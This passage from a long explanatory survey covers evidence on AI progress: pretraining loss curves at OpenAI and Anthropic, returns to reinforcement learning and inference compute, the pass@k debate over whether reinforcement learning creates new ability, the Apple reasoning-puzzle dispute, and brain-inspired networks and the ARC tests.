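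Under the formula, steady growth in resources makes loss fall more and more slowly, so steady growth alone can't explain the steep fall. How much resources had to grow depends on the floor, which nobody knows for this data. If the exponents of the corrected formula apply, a fall from 0.902 to 0.761 takes about 11 times the effective computing power with a floor of 0.50, and about 100 times with a floor of 0.65. Effective computing power counts better recipes as well as more hardware. Pachocki attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in small part to AI systems doing the research.

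Pachocki acknowledged the unknown floor and three other weaknesses. Companies train and test on different data, so their losses are hard to compare. Nobody cares about predicting code for its own sake. Loss also leaves out whatever happens after pretraining, most importantly chain-of-thought reasoning, the long written working that reasoning models produce. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly near the floor while each small fall brings a larger gain in intelligence. If he is right, loss would be a poor way to detect a plateau, because the curve could flatten during either stagnation or rapid progress.

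The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the figures in his newsletter, thezvi, doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI admits that the sample is small. A separate concern is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one makes longer tokens, each is harder to predict, and the loss per token rises even when the model is just as good. If uncorrected, this change could hide some progress around 2024, but it would not produce a fall in 2026.

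Two other results make a pure artefact less likely. Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's sample, with the same tokenizer, and got 0.819, which suggests that a model can get well below 0.9 without having trained on OpenAI's code. The second result is Anthropic's own loss curve, which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), presented in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, his reply to Pachocki on 4 December.

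Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. The Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists Anthropic's values. Loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026, counting an unreleased model, it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year. Anthropic's loss therefore also fell more than twice as fast in the later period, though the speedup was much smaller than OpenAI's.

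### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan also compared loss with ability, which he measured with Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and 机器之心 report the scores for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
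| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was less capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Most of these gains came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which barely affects loss. Faisal quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

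A flat loss curve is weak evidence of a plateau. thezvi notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Reasoning models arrived during that time.

The opposite puzzle appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell sharply but neither the ECI nor METR's capability index showed a break in its trend. METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested an explanation in a research note that Techkoll summarises. Models also differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. OpenAI's earlier models improved mainly in that skill and the 2026 models mainly in prediction, so the combined trend could stay smooth even though the rate of improvement in each skill changed. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the table.

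Loss also does not predict which abilities will appear, partly because it is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy. Suppose one token in a thousand is the crucial step of an argument, and a new model gives the right step a probability of 90% where the old one gave 1%. The average loss falls by ln(90)/1000, or 0.0045, which is too little to notice on OpenAI's chart and could also come from slightly better predictions of indentation.

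A small gain in accuracy per step can also turn failure into success on a long task, so an ability can seem to appear suddenly if you look only at whether the task was completed. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent jumps come from this all-or-nothing scoring and disappear when researchers give partial credit. Partial credit can reveal gradual progress in advance only if someone is already measuring the ability.

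GPT-4's loss was easier to predict than some of its abilities. OpenAI's researchers accurately predicted the finished model's loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But on Hindsight Neglect, a test in which models judge whether a bet was wise regardless of its outcome, earlier models had done worse as they grew, and GPT-4 unexpectedly reversed the trend.

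Pachocki likewise wrote that nobody could have known in advance that strong mathematical ability would appear at a loss of about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026, so at that year's pace the company would reach 0.70 in about February 2027.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

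Since loss misses reinforcement learning, researchers need another formula for it. Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time looking for one. They trained models on mathematics problems with checkable answers and tracked the share of unseen problems that the models solved. An S-curve fitted best:

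P = P₀ + (M − P₀) / (1 + (h/C)^s)

P is the share solved after using computing power C on this training, and P₀ is the share solved at the start. M is the ceiling, h is the computing power that brings P halfway from P₀ to M, and s sets how steeply P rises.

For example, a model that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with s equal to 1, would solve 24% of the problems at a tenth of h, 40% at h, 56% at ten times h and just under 60% at a hundred times h. The first two tenfold increases in computing power each add 16 percentage points, and the third adds three.

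A share of problems solved can't exceed 100%, so some flattening was inevitable. Khatri and colleagues found that the ceiling can be well below 100% and depends on the training recipe. Many popular adjustments only changed how quickly a model reached its ceiling, but others raised it. For example, doing the network's final calculation with more precise numbers lifted the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Larger models also had higher ceilings. The fits were good enough that the team predicted the second half of a 100,000-hour run from the first half.

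These experiments are direct evidence that training one model with one recipe on one set of problems will reach a limit. They are much weaker evidence of a limit for the whole industry, which keeps changing all three. A different kind of experiment is needed to test whether reinforcement learning creates new ability or only brings out what the model learned in pretraining.

### Returns to inference compute

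A user can also apply more compute to the finished model. The simplest way is to run it repeatedly and keep an answer that passes a check. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance and three hundred give 95%. Repeated attempts are well worth the extra compute for proofs and for programs with tests, but they help much less when nobody can tell which answer is right.

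Reasoning models improve by writing longer chains of steps. In the charts that OpenAI published with o1, scores rise along a roughly straight line, but computing power is on a logarithmic axis, so each equal gain requires multiplying the computing power by a constant factor. OpenAI did not label that axis with amounts.

In 2025, Ord measured how o1's score on a mathematics contest rose with compute. Using 100 times as much compute for inference raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. Matching a gain from inference therefore takes roughly the square of the increase in compute, so reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much where inference needs 100 times as much. Companies could afford such increases at first because reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the training bill. Ord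 argued that these cheap gains would run out once reinforcement learning cost as much as pretraining.

Inference also costs money each time a model is used. When OpenAI tested o3 on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles in December 2024, using 172 times more computing power raised its score from 75.7% to 87.5%. Ord has since argued that the cost of running the best agents is rising exponentially too, and that some now cost nearly as much per hour as a person. If so, part of the upward trend in ability would come from higher spending on inference.

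Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view. One way to check is to compare how quickly the cost of a run and the length of the tasks double. If cost grows no faster than task length, an AI system is not getting more expensive per hour of human work it replaces. Even when the first success is very expensive, the next model often does the same job for much less, so a high price may only delay the use of an ability.

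### Hooker's argument against scaling

In the essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Sara Hooker, a former head of research at the AI company Cohere, argues against relying on size to improve AI. Hooker writes that the link between computing power and performance is uncertain and changing quickly, and that small models now regularly beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, outperformed the 180-billion-parameter Falcon of 2023 with less than a twentieth of the parameters and about a fifth of the training compute. Hooker adds that scaling laws predict loss far better than useful abilities, and expects more from better data, inference compute and systems that learn by interacting with the world.

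Much of the later evidence supports this. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly moved for almost three years, while the models became far more capable. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including models that were the best available, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In the table of corrected constants, training a trillion-parameter model on the 2022 recipe takes roughly 10^26 operations.

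By OpenAI's measure, pretraining improved faster in 2026 than at any time since GPT-3.5. Pachocki credits both computing power and research for the steep fall in loss, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate their effects. Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, 机器之心 reports. The phrase "slow death" in Hooker's title fits the decline of judging a model by the size of its final training run, but not the progress of pretraining itself.

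## Experiments on what reinforcement learning adds

Most of the gains since late 2024 came with reinforcement learning. This training may create new abilities, in which case it could keep doing so as companies spend more on it. Or it may only make the model reliable at things it could already do occasionally after pretraining. In that case, the gains will end once the model does all of those things reliably, and further progress will have to come from elsewhere, mainly pretraining. Researchers have mostly studied this question on small open models, which they can test both before and after reinforcement learning.

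### Pass@k

To find out which problems a model can solve at all, researchers let it try each one many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A model that solves a problem on 5% of independent tries has a pass@64 of about 96%, by the earlier formula for repeated attempts.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@64 at the same time. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems on 5% of tries. After training, it solves seven of them on 80% of tries and never solves the other three. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 56%, but pass@64 falls from 96% to 70%.

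No number of failed tries proves that a model can never solve a problem. When the answers are short numbers, some successes are lucky guesses.

### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found this kind of crossing in real models. They tested mathematics, programming and questions about images, mostly on Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models were ahead on a single try, in one case by nearly 30 percentage points, but the original models caught up within tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about nine points ahead at 128 tries. During one training run, the share of training problems solved on a single try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256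 tries fell.

Lucky guesses explain little of this. The team read the base model's working on 25 school-level problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where passing all the tests by luck is close to impossible. Distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger one, instead raised the whole curve.

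The changes that reinforcement learning makes to a model's text can also be small. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. Reinforcement learning had raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students. The team then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's top choice for the next token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", with no other change, recovered 35% of it.

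A small share of the tokens can still account for a large share of the skill, just as a chess player who is told the best move at two critical points will win many more games. The borrowed tokens also nearly doubled the length of the base model's answers, so they affected much more than the places where they appeared.

### Why a model needs an occasional success

A common form of reinforcement learning, GRPO, has the model try each problem several times and compares the tries with one another. Each try gets a reward r of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The algorithm then calculates an advantage:

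A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The size of the advantage determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces or discourages the steps of a try. If one of eight tries succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65 and each failure's is about −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If a model succeeds once in a thousand tries, less than 1% of its groups of eight will contain a success to learn from.

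To test how much this matters, Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small models two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then into 53451. The models carried out each operation almost perfectly, but none completed a mixed chain of two to four operations on any of 150 test problems, with 64 tries at each.

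Reinforcement learning on such chains then did not improve two of the models. The third, a Gemma model, reached 48% accuracy. According to its logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before training, which gave reinforcement learning enough correct solutions to start from.

Qu also gave the models 100 worked examples of chains before the reinforcement learning. After these examples, one of the two models that had previously learned nothing succeeded on 6% of tries, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45%. Its pass@64 rose from 18% to 48%, so the training also increased the range of problems it could solve. With 300 examples, reinforcement learning raised the same model's success rate from 75% to 99%, but its pass@64 only from 89% to 100%. When the base model already does well, pass@k has little room to rise at large k, which helps to explain why the two sides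 of this dispute get different results.

Developers can supply correct solutions that a model rarely or never finds itself. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for problems near the limit of what each model could solve in 256 tries. They gave the model worked solutions to 20 of these problems, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning, and ran this cycle three times. Pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models on average, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by half a point. Some of the new ability came from the teacher that supplied the solutions, so the result is better evidence of how to extend what a model can solve than of what reinforcement learning does unaided.

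### Combining skills

The best evidence that reinforcement learning creates ability comes from tasks that combine skills the model already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model to predict what individual functions do to a string of text. Reinforcement learning on combinations of functions then taught it to handle combinations it had not seen, including some longer than any in training. The skill carried over to a different task whose basic operations the model already knew. Next-token training on the same data produced neither result. In a post about the work, Yuan and colleagues argued that the pass@k evidence that reinforcement learning adds no new ability holds only on tasks where the base model already does well.

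For models to learn to combine operations, their training has to include combinations. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found that practice on single operations, such as inserting one item into a list, barely helped with sequences of insertions and deletions, while practice on sequences helped with both sequences and single operations. Training on combinations also works on larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on ordinary problems chained in pairs and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy, against 40% with ordinary training, and a 30-billion-parameter model reached 78%, against 58%.

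However, *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to combine steps only if the model had already seen some worked combinations. A model that had only the separate skills gained nothing. This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result, unless their model could sometimes combine functions before reinforcement learning. Nobody can rule that out, because the model had gone through ordinary pretraining.

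Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this doubt by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language. The language's rules replace strings of letters with single letters. For example, with the rules ae → c and bc → a, the model can shorten "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". The task was to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens, but the harder problems needed more steps than would fit.

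On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems with 1,024 tries per problem. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 tries, because it had begun to merge steps and go straight from "bae" to "a". The pretraining data contained no merged steps. Training the model only on its own successful answers helped at first, but the gains levelled off because the model also copied the invalid steps that some of those answers contained. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures, so it discourages steps that are more common in the failures.

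The team got a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. On 7 of 9 circuits, the model correctly used a shortcut that nobody had shown it and that training had never required. But these problems were hard because of the token limit. The base models had already learned every rule, and with more tokens they might have solved the problems the long way. Training taught them a faster procedure, which is a real ability but much less than a new idea.

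Longer training may also matter. Abdulsalam and colleagues cite ProRL (Liu and colleagues, 2025), which argues that prolonged reinforcement learning enables a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports mixed results. After training, a small mathematics model solved 29 school problems it had previously got wrong, but the base model could solve all 29 within 64 tries. In another run, most of the early gain came from answering in the right format, but 2,000 further steps raised accuracy under lenient marking from 30% to 41%.

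Training length alone cannot be the explanation, since in Yue and colleagues' experiment pass@256 fell as training continued. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found gains in pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult but within the model's reach.

The kind of task may also matter. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained an agent to answer questions that need two searches, where the second depends on what the first one finds. With 64 tries at each of 100 questions, the trained agent solved five that the base model could not and failed one that the base model solved. This is only weak evidence of new ability, because a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally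 likely. The comparison with a model that had learned from worked examples of the same questions shows a clearer difference. The agent solved nine questions that this model missed, and missed one that this model solved.

In experiments, models trained with reinforcement learning have mostly failed at problems that need a new kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills. The models improved greatly at each skill but showed little ability to combine them, and their accuracy was near zero on most problems that needed a different strategy. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learning to write simulation programs suddenly improved after about 200 training steps and could then combine its skills, but it still almost never solved problems with qualitatively new behaviour. These results seem to fit Boden's distinction between exploring a set of rules and changing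 them. They support the claim that further gains need a new idea, but only for small models and fairly short training.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models have a more basic limit. They tested the models on four kinds of puzzle that can be made steadily longer, including the Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 2^n − 1 moves with n discs. They also compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without long reasoning, allowing both versions the same number of tokens. The versions without long reasoning did as well or better on easy puzzles, while the reasoning versions did better on medium ones. On hard puzzles, both versions' accuracy fell to zero however many tries they had.

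In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs. Near that point they wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the correct procedure did not help.

A reply followed within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, made three main objections:

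- At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only 12 or 13 discs. Some models also cut their answers short, explaining that the full list would be too long.
- One puzzle involves ferrying pairs of people across a river under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, it has no solution, yet the Apple team had counted these cases as failures.
- When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 discs, four leading models usually wrote a correct one. Lawsen ran only a few trials.

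The Apple team then dropped the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 discs. Their main result still held. Solving the eight-disc tower takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's estimate, and the models typically made an illegal or wrong move after about 40 moves. Cutting an answer short cannot explain a mistake that early. Most models also failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

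The programs show that the models could reproduce a famous procedure, which probably appeared many times in their pretraining data, but not that they could carry out its steps without running code. This weakness matters much less for an agent that can run its own programs. The Apple team excluded such tools because they wanted to test reasoning.

### Small errors in long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, interpret the Apple results differently. The models follow the right plan for many moves and then slip, so the failure is one of execution. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability p^t. Setting this equal to a success rate s gives the longest task it can manage at that rate:

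t = ln(s) / ln(p)

At even odds, s is 0.5, which gives the earlier figures of 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disc doubles the number of moves, so the success rate given by the formula falls sharply enough to look like a collapse.

| Discs | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
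| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth adds only three or four discs. The formula does not explain the models' failures on the river puzzle, since 99% accuracy would give a 90% chance of getting through 11 moves. On that puzzle, the models seem to have had trouble finding a plan.

The same arithmetic can make steady progress look like a plateau. Each doubling of task length requires halving the error rate, so accuracy per step goes from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75%. On a test of short questions, these gains would soon be too small to notice, even while the length of task a model could complete kept doubling.

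The formula assumes that accuracy per step stays constant and that models never correct themselves. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a list of words, each with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but without written reasoning even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps. Accuracy per step dropped as the task went on, partly because models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Larger models did this too, but reasoning models in the Qwen3 family did not.

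The team then gave leading reasoning models all the words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432. By the formula, GPT-5 makes roughly one error in 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in 1,900, a difference of about 0.04 percentage points in accuracy per step. Adding numbers is a narrow task. In real work, an agent can notice and undo mistakes, but it can also go wrong in many more ways.

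### From small models to frontier systems

Most of the models in the reinforcement learning experiments had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and many were trained on a single artificial task. Leading companies train much larger models on far more varied problems. The curves fitted to reinforcement learning results levelled off at higher performance for larger models, so a small model's failure to learn something is poor evidence that a large one will fail too.

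The need for an occasional success should hold at any size, because a group of tries that all fail provides no training signal for GRPO. But a better base model occasionally succeeds on harder problems, and OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026. Training on moderately difficult problems can also bring harder ones within reach, as long as there are no large gaps in difficulty. So progress as a whole could continue even if reinforcement learning only brought out existing ability. There may also be a lot of that ability left to bring out. Yue and colleagues found that their trained models' accuracy on one try was still more than 40 points below what the base model could reach in 256 tries.

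The Apple paper, by Shojaee and colleagues, is one of the few public sources of evidence on larger models. On MATH-500, an older set of problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models had similar pass@k with and without long reasoning when given the same token budget. The reasoning versions did better on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. Shojaee and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the AIME problems needed more reasoning or because fewer of them had leaked into the training data.

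All of these experiments used tasks whose answers a program can check, so they provide little evidence about whether reinforcement learning can improve judgement on other tasks. For mathematics, the most informative test would be to give the base models behind today's best systems thousands of tries at the open problems those systems have solved. Outsiders cannot run this test because the companies do not release those base models.

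## Does knowledge of human thinking improve today's models?

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviors a model already shows at least occasionally, so it matters what the model does when it gets stuck. Psychologists know a good deal about what people do in that situation. Developers could use that knowledge to train models in the habits of good problem solvers, or they could copy the structure of the brain. They could also use psychology only to identify what people can do that machines can't, and then look for any method that gives machines those abilities.

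### Habits of good problem solvers

The programmers of the General Problem Solver wrote people's habits into its code. Developers can now put such habits into training data, and one experiment suggests that the habits make a large difference. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two open models of about three billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by basic arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

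The team looked for four habits in the models' written reasoning: checking results, backtracking from an approach that isn't working, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama even before the training. Its accuracy jumped around step 30 of the training, when its answers also became much longer.

To test whether the habits caused the improvement, the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write examples of Countdown reasoning that showed chosen habits, then trained the models on them before reinforcement learning. After training on examples that included backtracking, Llama improved as much as Qwen had. With control examples that contained either no reasoning or meaningless filler of the same length, Llama reached only about 30 to 35%, so longer answers alone did not help.

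Another version used only examples that ended in wrong answers, and Llama did as well with these as with correct ones. A failed attempt can still demonstrate useful steps, such as checking that 8 × 35 is too high and trying something else. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen this behavior where it works.

These examples were all about Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also continued Llama's pretraining on more general text, mathematical web pages in which the four habits were common. Llama again matched Qwen. People wrote most of those pages, so models probably pick up many human habits in pretraining without anyone planning it.

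When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened subgoals and working backwards, which were the basis of the General Problem Solver. This may be because Countdown is a small game. Four numbers can form at most 7,680 expressions that use each number once, so trying combinations and checking them works well. That method would work much less well for a long proof. The experiment covers only small models and one game, but it suggests that developers can supply a variety of human habits and let training select the useful ones.

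### People and models on the same problems

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, looked at a much wider range of habits. They drew on research on human cognition to list 28 elements of reasoning. The elements are properties of sound reasoning, such as consistency; ways of controlling one's own thinking, such as judging whether one can solve the problem; ways of organising knowledge, such as by cause or by time; and operations such as checking.

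The team collected about 192,000 written records of reasoning, or traces, from 18 models. GPT-4.1 marked where each element appeared and scored it 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. The team also recruited people online to think aloud while solving 30 everyday problems, such as working out why a friend takes two days to answer messages. This gave 1,346 human traces, which the team compared with 450 from 15 models on the same problems.

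The models used every element that people used. After adjusting for length, 25 of the 28 were more common in the models' traces, although people who think aloud tend to leave familiar steps unsaid. Models and people differed more in when they used the elements. On problems with no clear goal or method, people talked more about their goals and the limits of their knowledge than on well-defined problems. Models did so less, and also checked their work less. Li and colleagues suggest that models learned to check themselves by training on tasks with verifiable answers. If so, that supports the view that current methods mainly improve performance on checkable tasks.

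Wrong answers were also harder to detect from a model's trace than from a person's. People's average score for logical coherence was 1.81 when they got the answer right and 1.02 when they got it wrong. For models the difference was only 0.18.

Models typically began by deriving steps towards a solution, while successful traces more often began by picking out the relevant features of the problem. The team therefore turned the pattern of successful traces for each type of problem into written instructions. For a dilemma, a model had to identify the conflicting values, list ways to resolve the conflict and work out the consequences of each. The table shows how these instructions changed the accuracy of 15 open models, in percentage points.

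| Models | All problems | Ill-defined problems | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest five | −3.6 | +0.8 | +3.2 |
| Middle five | +1.0 | +2.7 | +8.0 |
| Strongest five | +5.3 | +9.7 | +18.8 |
| All fifteen | +0.9 | +4.4 | +10.0 |

Following a plan while solving a problem is itself demanding, which may be why the weakest models got worse. The strongest five had between 8 and 70 billion parameters and were much weaker than the best models of 2026. It's unclear whether today's leading models would gain more, as the trend in the table suggests, or already do most of this unprompted.

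The large gain on dilemmas is less impressive than it looks. Dilemmas have no correct answer, so GPT-4.1 graded each response against one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the instructions. Some of the gain may therefore have come from answers that were more like Claude's but no better. The team also compared the instructions with no instructions, rather than with general advice of the same length. Gandhi and colleagues used filler examples to guard against a similar problem.

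### A network modelled on the brain

In June 2025, a very small network seemed to show that copying the brain's structure could help. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), by Guan Wang and colleagues, started from the idea that the brain is a hierarchy whose levels work at different speeds. Their network, HRM, had two modules. The fast module worked on details for several steps, then the slow one updated the overall plan and restarted the fast one. An outer loop repeated the whole process so that HRM could refine its answer.

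HRM had only 27 million parameters, and its designers trained it on about 1,000 tasks. They reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried HRM on puzzles it had kept secret. HRM scored 32%, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to the summary *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*. The foundation then removed or replaced individual parts of HRM to see how much the score changed. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that replacing the hierarchy with a similarly sized transformer, the standard design behind language models, made little difference. The outer loop contributed much more, especially during training. Training on other puzzles also helped little,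 because HRM mostly learned the particular puzzles in the test from their worked examples.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau then built the Tiny Recursive Model, a smaller network without HRM's two modules. It keeps a current answer and a set of working notes. A single network revises the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times. With 7 million parameters, about a quarter as many as HRM, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also notes that HRM's gains may have come from the repetition rather than the hierarchy.

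*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that about 11 percentage points of the smaller network's score came from having it solve many altered copies of each puzzle and vote on the answer. Without the label identifying each puzzle, it solved none. By September 2026 an ordinary transformer with 75 million parameters had solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). Its designers built it around the layout of the grids, without reference to the brain.

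HRM's original score showed that a network with a brain-like hierarchy could solve some of the puzzles, but not that the hierarchy was the reason, because HRM also used an outer loop and many altered copies of its training puzzles. Without an ablation to measure what each part contributed, researchers may credit whichever part interests them most.

Ablations also have limits. If two parts do the same job, removing either one may change little even though the system needs one of them. A hierarchy that adds nothing to a small puzzle solver might still help a much larger network. Thinking about the brain may also have led HRM's designers to try repeated refinement, which did work, even if its similarity to the brain isn't the reason.

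### Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

Psychology can also identify abilities to aim for without specifying how to build them. Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues took this approach in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). One of their examples was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo while jumping between ice floes. After about 924 hours of play, DeepMind's game-playing program scored less than a tenth as much as a professional games tester who had practised for two hours. Lake and colleagues proposed that machines lacked the knowledge people already have of objects, causes and other agents' goals, as well as the human ability to build new concepts out of old ones.

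François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, turned this kind of comparison into a definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data. Intelligence is instead the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the averaging over tasks, the core of the formula is:

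G / (P + E)

G is how far a task goes beyond what the system has already encountered, P is the relevant knowledge it started with, and E is the experience it needed. If two systems become equally skilled at the same task but one needs a tenth of the knowledge and experience, that one counts as ten times as intelligent. Nobody knows how to measure P and E for a large language model, so researchers can use the formula to guide the design of tests but can't calculate it.

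Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to require only knowledge that young children have, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea of an object. In early 2024, the best score on ARC-AGI-1 was still 33%, even though language models had grown much larger over the previous four years. Reasoning models ended the stall, and Claude Opus 5 has since reached 97.5%.

Human scores depend on who takes the test. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, while crowd workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts, and about nine or ten people tried each one. The human score of 100% therefore describes the panel as a whole, and few individuals would reach it.

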